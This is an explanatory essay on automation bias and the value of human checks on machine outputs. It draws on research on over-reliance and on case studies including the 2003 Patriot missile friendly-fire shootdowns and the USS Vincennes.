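Some errors do more harm than others. If M is the harm from letting a machine's error through and W is the harm from overruling a correct output, checking is worthwhile when edM is greater than (1 − e)fW + c. The person who overrules 4% of correct outputs raises the total error rate from 5% to 5.8%, but he can still reduce harm if the machine's errors are all dangerous prescriptions and each does ten times as much harm as withholding a safe medicine. In 100 cases he prevents three dangerous prescriptions and withholds about four safe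 medicines, so he prevents much more harm than he causes.

The Royal Majesty accident shows that checking a machine can be worthwhile even when it almost never fails, because a single failure can be expensive. If the ship's officers had compared the GPS with the Loran-C every hour for three and a half years, taking a minute each time, they would have spent about 510 hours, or less if the ship was often in port. If those checks had prevented the $7 million accident, they would have saved nearly $14,000 for each hour spent.

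The person who decides whether to check a machine's answer is often not the one most harmed if it is wrong. Checking a drug reference takes a doctor a minute, while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. Skipping the check may save the doctor trouble and still be a mistake, because the harm to the patient counts too.

These calculations use averages, but the chance of error may be higher in some cases, such as when a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses or when two instruments disagree. It therefore makes more sense to use quick checks that are likely to reveal trouble than to check every case equally. This is harder with omissions, because when a machine misses something and gives no alert, the user has no reason to single out that case.

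### Is it a bias at all?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the research on complacency in 2000, arguing that a missed fault does not prove that the operator was monitoring too little, because a person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once. Even someone who divides his attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. This reasoning supports Moray's complaint that the word "complacency" blames the operator. *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the complaint from their paper.

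Suppose an operator checks a gauge every fifteen seconds, and a fault shows on it for ten. The operator will see about two thirds of such faults. If checking more often would do more harm to the operator's other tasks than it would prevent here, fifteen seconds is the right interval, even though a third of the faults are missed. Moray and Inagaki concluded that researchers should first work out how often an ideal monitor would look, and call people complacent only if they look less often than that.

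*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this test to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored at a higher cost than the others, so their monitoring fell short. But it became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. This counts against the loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, at least over the length of a simulator session. The optimal strategy in the sampling model was also the same however reliable the automation was, while under the cost rule above, a check is worth more when the machine fails more often. Whether a researcher judges an operator's monitoring to be adequate can therefore depend on which costs the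 researcher puts into the model.

Skitka's students without an aid missed very few of the events in question, so there was time to see them, which answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. But even an ideal monitor would look at the gauges less often if an aid reported most events, and would miss more of the events it did not report, so a higher number of misses is not enough to show a mistake. The stronger evidence is that students with the aid tracked their target no better, so the attention they withdrew from the gauges brought no measurable benefit to their tracking. The objection has less force in the prescribing experiment, where the researchers measured checking itself and students could look up the evidence in a reference whenever they wanted. It still applies to accidents in which investigators know only that the operator missed something.

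Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself. They call it a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers have adopted as if it were scientific. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea down into measurable parts. An investigator may say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that such explanations cannot be falsified and that people easily apply them to situations they were not meant for. They want researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on how people perform.

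This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, but much of the experimental research already meets it. A computer can log whether someone opens a drug reference, and a researcher can use that record to predict an error before it happens. Claims about automation bias have also proved falsifiable. For example, Lyell and Coiera found evidence against the view that it occurs only when people have several tasks. The criticism applies more to Parasuraman and Manzey's concept of complacency potential, which can explain any result unless a researcher measures it before the machine fails.

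Someone may accept a machine's wrong answers because he relies on it too much, or because he cannot tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose a person has no idea which 5% of a machine's answers are wrong. If he overrules one answer in ten at random, the total error rate rises to 14%. His best policy is to accept every answer, even though a researcher would record that he over-relied on the machine each time it was wrong.

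Now take a person who could catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overrule only 2% of the correct outputs, but who accepts everything out of habit. Her error rate is 5% when it could be 3.9%, and the difference of 1.1 percentage points comes from misplaced reliance. She needs to use the ability to spot errors that she already has. The man who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones needs better information or more knowledge, and urging him to be more critical would make his results worse.

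The distinction is useful, but a person's ability to tell good advice from bad depends partly on whether they check it. A student who never opens the drug reference cannot tell a false alert from a true one, and obeying the alert may then be sensible. Any mistake lay in her earlier decision not to open the reference. Mosier and Skitka's definition describes this behaviour, which can be observed whether or not one calls it a bias. Calling it a mistake also requires judging that the check was worth the effort.

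### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest measure of reliance, how often people agree with the machine, is a poor one because it doesn't separate agreement with correct advice from agreement with incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Under the definition they use, appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. In the formula for the combined error rate, over-reliance (the rate of accepting incorrect advice) is 1 − d, and under-reliance (the rate of rejecting correct advice) is f.

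Even these measures can count errors that people would have made anyway as over-reliance. Suppose an AI system answers 20 questions wrongly, and a person had already given the same wrong answer to eight of them before seeing its advice. She keeps those eight answers and switches to the system's answer on six of the other 12, so she ends up agreeing with 14 of the 20 wrong answers, or 70%. But the advice could mislead her only on the 12 questions where she had initially disagreed, so her over-reliance rate is 50%.

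Researchers therefore often ask for an unaided answer first, then show the advice and ask for a final answer. Twenty of the 22 studies used this kind of sequential procedure at least in part, and four used a concurrent one, in which people see the case and the advice together. In the sequential procedure, people over-rely on the advice if they change a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice, and under-rely on it if they keep a wrong answer after good advice. If the first answer and the advice were both right, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the advice.

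Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice may change how they use that advice. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the machine's and has a reason to defend it. In ordinary use the machine's answer often comes first, so a sequential experiment may find less over-reliance than there is at work. This procedure is also hard to use for monitoring, because people would have to watch the whole process once without the machine to give an unaided first answer. Experiments on monitoring usually compare different groups instead, and the prescribing experiment compared each student's work with and without alerts.

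Some researchers measure how much people check a system's output instead of whether their answers are right. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with the help of AI, recorded time, clicks and the number of pages participants visited. On one level of the system, participants warned about its errors spent an average of 121 seconds, compared with 234 seconds for the control group. But they clicked more often and spent longer on that level's detailed pages (74 seconds against 48). One indicator is therefore not enough, since the warning seems to have reduced checking when measured by total time on the level, but increased it when measured by clicks or time on the detailed pages. The groups had only 28 and 33 members and individuals varied widely, so chance may explain some of these differences.

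The quality of finished work reveals even less about the person, because someone who copies the AI's answer may score as well as a skilled user. Peh and colleagues describe this with a formula from the theory of testing. If c is the chance that the AI's own answer passes and F is the chance that the person can do the human part of the task, the chance of a pass is

P = c + (1 − c)F

Suppose the AI passes a task 70% of the time on its own. A person who contributes nothing then passes 70% of the time, and one who can do the human part half the time passes 85% of the time. Peh and colleagues show that the information a task gives about the person is multiplied by 1 − c/P, where c is the AI's pass rate alone and P is the person's pass rate with the AI. For the second person this is about 0.18, so the task gives less than a fifth of the information it would if copying the AI never worked. They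 recommend measuring a person's understanding separately, with the AI switched off. They also cite Riedl and Weidmann, who found that the ability to work with AI is distinct from the ability to work alone, so an unaided test cannot replace a test of how well the person works with the machine.

### What changes with repeated use

Most of these measures treat a person's reliance as constant, but people learn from each use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates the possible effects of experience. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets a tool's help. The habituation effect is the difference, at the same point in time, between someone who has had the help all along and someone getting it for the first time. Together these make up the global effect, which compares constant help with none. The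 skilling effect is the difference that past help makes after the tool is taken away.

Suppose doctors make the right decision 80% of the time without a tool and 90% of the time when they first use it. After several months, they are right 86% of the time with the tool and 76% of the time if it fails. The immediate effect is a gain of ten percentage points, and habituation takes away four, leaving a global gain of six. The skilling effect is a loss of four points, from 80% to 76%. A one-afternoon trial would measure the ten-point gain. A longer trial would measure the six-point gain but miss the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared for the successors of her experienced operators.

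Habituation can also improve decisions. A doctor may learn which of a tool's recommendations to doubt, so that d rises and f falls. But he may also see so many useless alerts that he starts to ignore them all, which is a bad reason to rely on the tool less. Wang and Baiocchi also cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of it later. The order in which a machine succeeds and fails can therefore affect how much people rely on it, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

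This can distort the results of a common type of trial, in which each person gets help on some randomly chosen cases and not on others. The unaided cases are meant to show how people perform without the tool, but the people handling them have already used it. If it has made them less careful or less skilled, they will do worse on those cases than people who never had it, and the tool will look better than it is. The prescribing experiment also mixed aided and unaided cases, although its students saw only a few short cases and so had little chance to form habits.

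Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with established ones at the same point in the trial would show the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it would show the skilling effect. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. The other 223 could not separate a person's first response to a tool from the habits that form with use.

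## What happened with the Patriot missile crews in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied the shootdowns for the Army and concluded that misplaced trust in automation had contributed heavily. A British board of inquiry and an American advisory panel gave more weight to faulty identification equipment, loose classification rules and poor communications.

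### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for its crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals). The computer uses the object's flight path and other characteristics, including its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft automatically answer with a coded reply. The crew are supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as what other units can see, and to apply the rules of engagement.

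Patriot then either waits for an operator to authorise a launch (semi-automatic mode) or fires unless an operator stops it (automatic mode), as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk, but its automatic mode was a much bigger change. When Hawley asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where the automatic mode's logic came from, the engineer said Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to fire, its computer ran most of the battle without human input. That was reasonable for a system meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be no friendly aircraft and commanders would accept a high risk of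 error.

Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that its algorithms were too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

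### Confidence after the Gulf War

Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes this switch as trading control to the computer.

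According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and this self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. Patriot's record did not justify so much confidence. Scientists disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. A 1992 General Accounting Office report, quoted in a post in the AI Incident Database, found that the battery at Dhahran had failed to intercept a Scud because of a software fault that made its tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. Soldiers also described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot had not hit one, so the Army had no accident to learn from.

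After the war, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience and narrowed what they practised. In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that for 12 years officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied". Bainbridge had described this fading of unused skills 20 years earlier.

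In 1992, while working on a study of automated command for the air-defence community at Fort Bliss, Texas, Hawley warned the people developing the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode. He did not persuade them, and set out his argument in an unpublished paper. After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

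The version published in 2005 discusses the 2003 war, so it cannot show exactly what Hawley wrote in 1992. But he gave a similar warning in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), a report on work he did in 1992 and 1993. He wrote that operators removed from direct control may be slow to notice an abnormal situation and may lose the skills to deal with it, and that the problems caused by "clumsy" automation often become clearest during critical events. This warning was about automated systems in general and would have fitted many other accidents. Hawley says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often they will make them.

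### The Tornado

Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry and is the fullest public account of how this led to the loss of the Tornado.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

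The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards the base met these criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

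The Tornado did not reply because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF mode before take-off and it worked, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge in flight. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know about the fault and had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

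The Patriot battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled the whole device, the missing codes made no difference to the outcome.

The battery was also working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

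The US military's own investigation found no negligence and found that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so Patriot could keep tracking and classifying targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The term was dangerous because it sounds like a preparation for firing, when returning a launcher to "ready" was the last step before firing if the system was in automatic mode and had already selected a target.

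UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, had written in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns. On 2 April he was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier after a mission over Iraq.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries prepared, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a new type of missile that uses its own seeker to find its target as it approaches. There was no ballistic missile, but White's aircraft was nearby, and the PAC-3 hit it.

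US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

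The accounts may describe the same order. Hawley calls the instruction to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", so investigators could have recorded it as an order to launch. The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the system was tracking, because one describes a track that matched no real object and the other describes an aircraft that the computer misclassified. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal in 2011 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version than to his later one.

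What the case shows about automation bias depends on which account is right. If Central Command is right, people at three sites made a commission error by believing a wrong classification and acting on it. If Hawley is right, the tactical director believed the false track but had not yet decided to fire, and his fatal mistake was about which mode the batteries were in.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it decided he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight but had not done so. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight, and doubted that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

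The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so in practice this took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Two engagements in eleven

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by individual aircraft) in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

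Two aircraft is a tiny fraction of 41,000 sorties, but a large share of Patriot's engagements, because enemy missiles were so rare. Parasuraman and Riley's point about alarms for rare faults also applies here, except that a false alarm from Patriot could launch a missile.

The total of 11 also combines two types of target. Counting the F/A-18, crews engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real ballistic missiles. They engaged only one object, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's good results against ballistic missiles were therefore no evidence that its other classifications were reliable, and trusting them all equally was the kind of mistake Lee and See had warned about.

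### What the Army Research Laboratory found

The laboratory's study began when Major General Michael Vane, the chief of the Army's air-defence branch, asked in an email how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that crews trusted the automation too much and did not take in what their displays showed. Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and work. They reported to Vane that October.

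One of the two main problems they found was undisciplined automation, their term for automating functions without properly considering the effect on the people who must work with the result. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the system and overrule it when it was wrong. Parasuraman and Riley had called much the same practice "abuse".

The other problem was automation misuse by the crews, specifically automation bias, by which Hawley means unwarranted trust. The team was careful not to blame the crews too much, and traced their mistakes to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. The Army's own board of inquiry similarly criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "blind faith in technology".

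The evidence for undisciplined automation is stronger than the evidence for automation bias in the crews. Anyone can examine the design of automatic mode and see how little it left operators to do. But the team reconstructed events more than a year later, using interviews and documents. Unlike the computer logs in the prescribing experiment, these could not show exactly what each operator had looked at. The mistaken launches are also poor evidence of automation bias, because crews could have made them whether or not they neglected other information.

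### Training by drill

The British board found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but their training had concentrated on general types of threat rather than on those they would meet in Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

The Army's board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", as quoted by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. The board also criticised training built on "rote drills" instead of judgement. Hawley and colleagues explain that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and set up their equipment, as a fixed sequence of tasks. A trainee could pass each task and still be "clueless"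 about the battle as a whole.

Drills suit jobs in which a familiar signal determines the right action. A crew that practises firing whenever the symbol for a missile appears will get faster, but will not learn to question whether the symbol is wrong. Hawley calls such a crew brittle in the same way as the algorithms. The case led him to argue that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

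Better lessons alone would not have been enough. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice at a complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. The Army routinely moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

### What changed and what did not

The most direct technical change was a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, Patriot does not engage a target until an operator explicitly consents. Some units had kept using standby to prevent automatic launches, but Hawley considered standby a poor solution. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, Weapon Safe would probably have saved White, because the tactical director had not yet meant to fire. It would have been less likely to save the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it believed a missile was about to hit them.

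The Army also gave the chain of command more oversight of firing decisions. It put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews how to query the system about its classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. As of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches.

Training changed less than Hawley had hoped. His team and the Army's air-defence school ran a demonstration in which soldiers from a Patriot unit practised under expert instructors. The results were positive, and units could then acquire the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. In 2017, Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer and that operators still did not stay in their jobs long enough. Incidents like those of 2003 kept happening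 in tests of new software, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

More human control can also weaken a missile defence. The Defense Science Board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, and Hawley agrees that operators who insisted on approving every step of such a defence could be overwhelmed. Weapon Safe is a sensible setting when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying and enemy missiles are rare, but it may be a bad one when dozens of missiles arrive together.

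### Equipment, rules and communications

The British board named eight contributory factors. They included the crew's training and firing doctrine, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, the faulty IFF and the route the Tornado had to fly. The route's planners had not taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

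Changing some of these factors would have been enough to prevent the accident. The board concluded that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have stopped the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command therefore recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, neither of which depends on how much a Patriot crew trusts its computer.

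The Defense Science Board also began with IFF, writing that the encrypted mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It then criticised the weak links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Its third criticism, close to Hawley's, was that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

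### How much automation bias explains

The crew that shot down the Tornado checked the computer's classification by sending an IFF challenge. But the lack of an IFF reply was one of the reasons for that classification, so the check only repeated evidence the computer had already used. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had failed similarly because it compared two positions calculated from the same data. If interference produced the false track that Hawley describes, it may have affected more than one battery's radar, and agreement between the radars would have been equally misleading.

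By Jovchevski and colleagues' test, the Tornado case is therefore a weak example of automation bias. The crew had a minute, poor communications and almost no available evidence that the computer was wrong. They could have waited for the track to change, but waiting would have been very dangerous if the missile had been real. The F/A-18 case is a better example if Central Command's account is correct, though its summary did not explain what evidence the operators had overlooked. In Hawley's account, confusion about the mode explains the launch better than deference to the machine does.

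Automation bias in Hawley's broader sense explains more, because it covers the Army as well as the crews. If the Army had expected its system to make mistakes, it would probably have tested the missile criteria against friendly flight paths and trained crews to recognise false alarms. It might also have been slower to send a battery into action without its communications equipment. The Army's overconfidence is plausible and well documented, but it differs from the lapses in checking that Mosier and Skitka measured in experiments.

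The case also lacks a comparison with crews who worked without automation, and people misidentify friendly forces without it too. The Defense Science Board describes a third incident in the same war, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, reports that in 1994 two American fighter pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq as Iraqi and shot them down, killing 26 people. A Patriot crew with full manual control might have spared the F/A-18, but it could still have fired on the Tornado, given the same lack of an IFF response and the same minute to decide.

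## Is a semi-automatic system run by poorly trained staff in effect fully automatic?

In 2017, after 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In a 2024 policy brief, Kahn and colleagues credit him with the stronger claim that even a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic with such a crew. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire without a person's approval, so it can be fully automatic in effect only if the crew approves whatever it proposes.

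### The argument and its assumptions

Hawley does not set his argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. To control a machine's decision, a person needs information that could reveal a mistake and the expertise to interpret it.
2. A poorly trained crew lacks the expertise.
3. Such a crew cannot tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones, so it accepts them all.
4. The machine's output therefore settles what happens, even if a person presses the button.

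The expertise a crew needs depends on the task. Skitka's students had practised for only ten minutes, but they rejected about a third of their aid's wrong instructions because anyone could read the gauges. A Patriot operator has to judge whether a symbol on a screen stands for a missile or a friendly jet, which is much harder.

The argument also assumes that people who cannot judge an output will accept it. They might instead reject outputs at random or switch the system off. The assumption was reasonable for Patriot, because the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

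The formula for the combined error rate, e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f, shows how much a crew's skill matters. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases.

| Crew | Machine's errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overruled (f) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Skilled | 90% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Unskilled, accepts nearly everything | 5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Unskilled, sometimes overrules correct outputs | 5% | 1% | 2.9% |

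With the crew in the third row, the system performs almost exactly as it would without a crew, which is Hawley's point. But control is a matter of degree. A crew that caught half the errors would leave an error rate of 1%, and calling that system fully automatic would be misleading.

How often a crew agrees with the machine is a poor guide to how much control the crew has. In 10,000 decisions, the skilled crew would change 180 outputs and the unskilled crew in the third row would change 10. Both would accept more than 98% of the outputs, but they differ in how they handle the 200 that are wrong.

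The formula also leaves out decisions people make about the machine itself. Officers choose Patriot's mode and decide whether its launchers are ready to fire. After the loss of the Tornado in 2003, commanders put the launchers on standby.

It is unclear which mode the Patriot crews were using in each of the 2003 shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Breaking Defense's article *Artificial Stupidity* says the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down. The mode may have made little difference in that case, because a crew convinced that a missile was a minute away would probably have let Patriot fire in either mode.

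### The USS Vincennes

A poorly prepared crew can also do worse than the machine. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a naval air-defence system similar to Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs the event from the Pentagon's investigation and later accounts.

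The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors, after which the Navy gave its captains more freedom to fire. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and got no answer to their radio warnings. The aircraft appeared on their radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

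The captain's staff had told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis data showed it climbing. One likely source of the mistake was that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 now belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. Anyone who looked up 4474 could have seen the falling altitude of the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner's. The officer in charge of air defence could have checked the airliner's altitude on the system but did not.

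A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had no Aegis but received the same radar data. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft".

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat the case as one of too little trust in a machine. They write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Bode and Watts disagree, citing the Pentagon's finding that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, which required human judgment. On their account, the crew had no correct identification to reject and misread the aircraft's altitude under stress, a mistake that the system's handling of track numbers made easier. Bode and Watts's account is more convincing because it relies on what the investigators found the equipment could do.

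On either account, Hawley's sentence cannot be literally true of every poorly prepared crew. This was the first combat operation of an Aegis cruiser, and several senior crew members were reportedly unfamiliar with their computerised jobs. Yet the Aegis output did not determine the outcome, because the crew acted on a false belief that the data contradicted. They were more like the crew in the last row of the table, who add errors of their own.

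### Patriot and Aegis

The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues compares Patriot with Aegis to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage reliance on a machine. The two systems can do much the same things without human input.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an object | By hand, or with three sets of automatic rules | By hand, or in an automatic identification mode |
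| Selecting a target for a person to engage | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Firing unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode |

The three sets of rules in Aegis send IFF challenges, assign identities and remove false tracks from the display. A crew can turn on any of them without the others. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode".

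Kahn and colleagues place more weight on doctrine and training than on equipment. The Army at first told crews to avoid Patriot's automatic mode, but by 2002 its manual made automatic engagement the default. The Navy preferred to have people make the decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply.

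That manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of how the ship's crew had trained. Its advice also had a dangerous exception, which was that sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and no correct reply came. A crew following that rule would have fired on the Tornado, whose IFF was broken. Doubting one instrument does not make people cautious if they are instructed to treat missing information as a sign of danger.

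The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because Kahn and colleagues do not count each system's correct and mistaken engagements, and because a warship defending itself faces different threats from a battery on land. They conclude that accidents remain possible under either approach. Aegis involves more people than Patriot, whose control station has two operators, but extra people help only if they check different evidence, and on the Vincennes a false report passed through several people.

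### Trained crews without enough time or information

Hawley is not confident that good training can restore human control where poorly trained staff leave a system fully automatic in practice. He says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system. They have to stay alert for long periods and understand the whole situation well enough to intervene, and people do both badly. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. Simulators offer only limited help, because the extreme situations that most need human skill are the hardest to reproduce in training.

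Even an expert may not have enough time to catch errors. Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and found that several short-range ones, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Suppose the skilled crew from the first table would catch 90% of errors if it examined every case, but has time to examine only one in ten. It would then catch 9% of errors and leave an error rate of 1.8%, almost as high as the unskilled crew's 1.9%.

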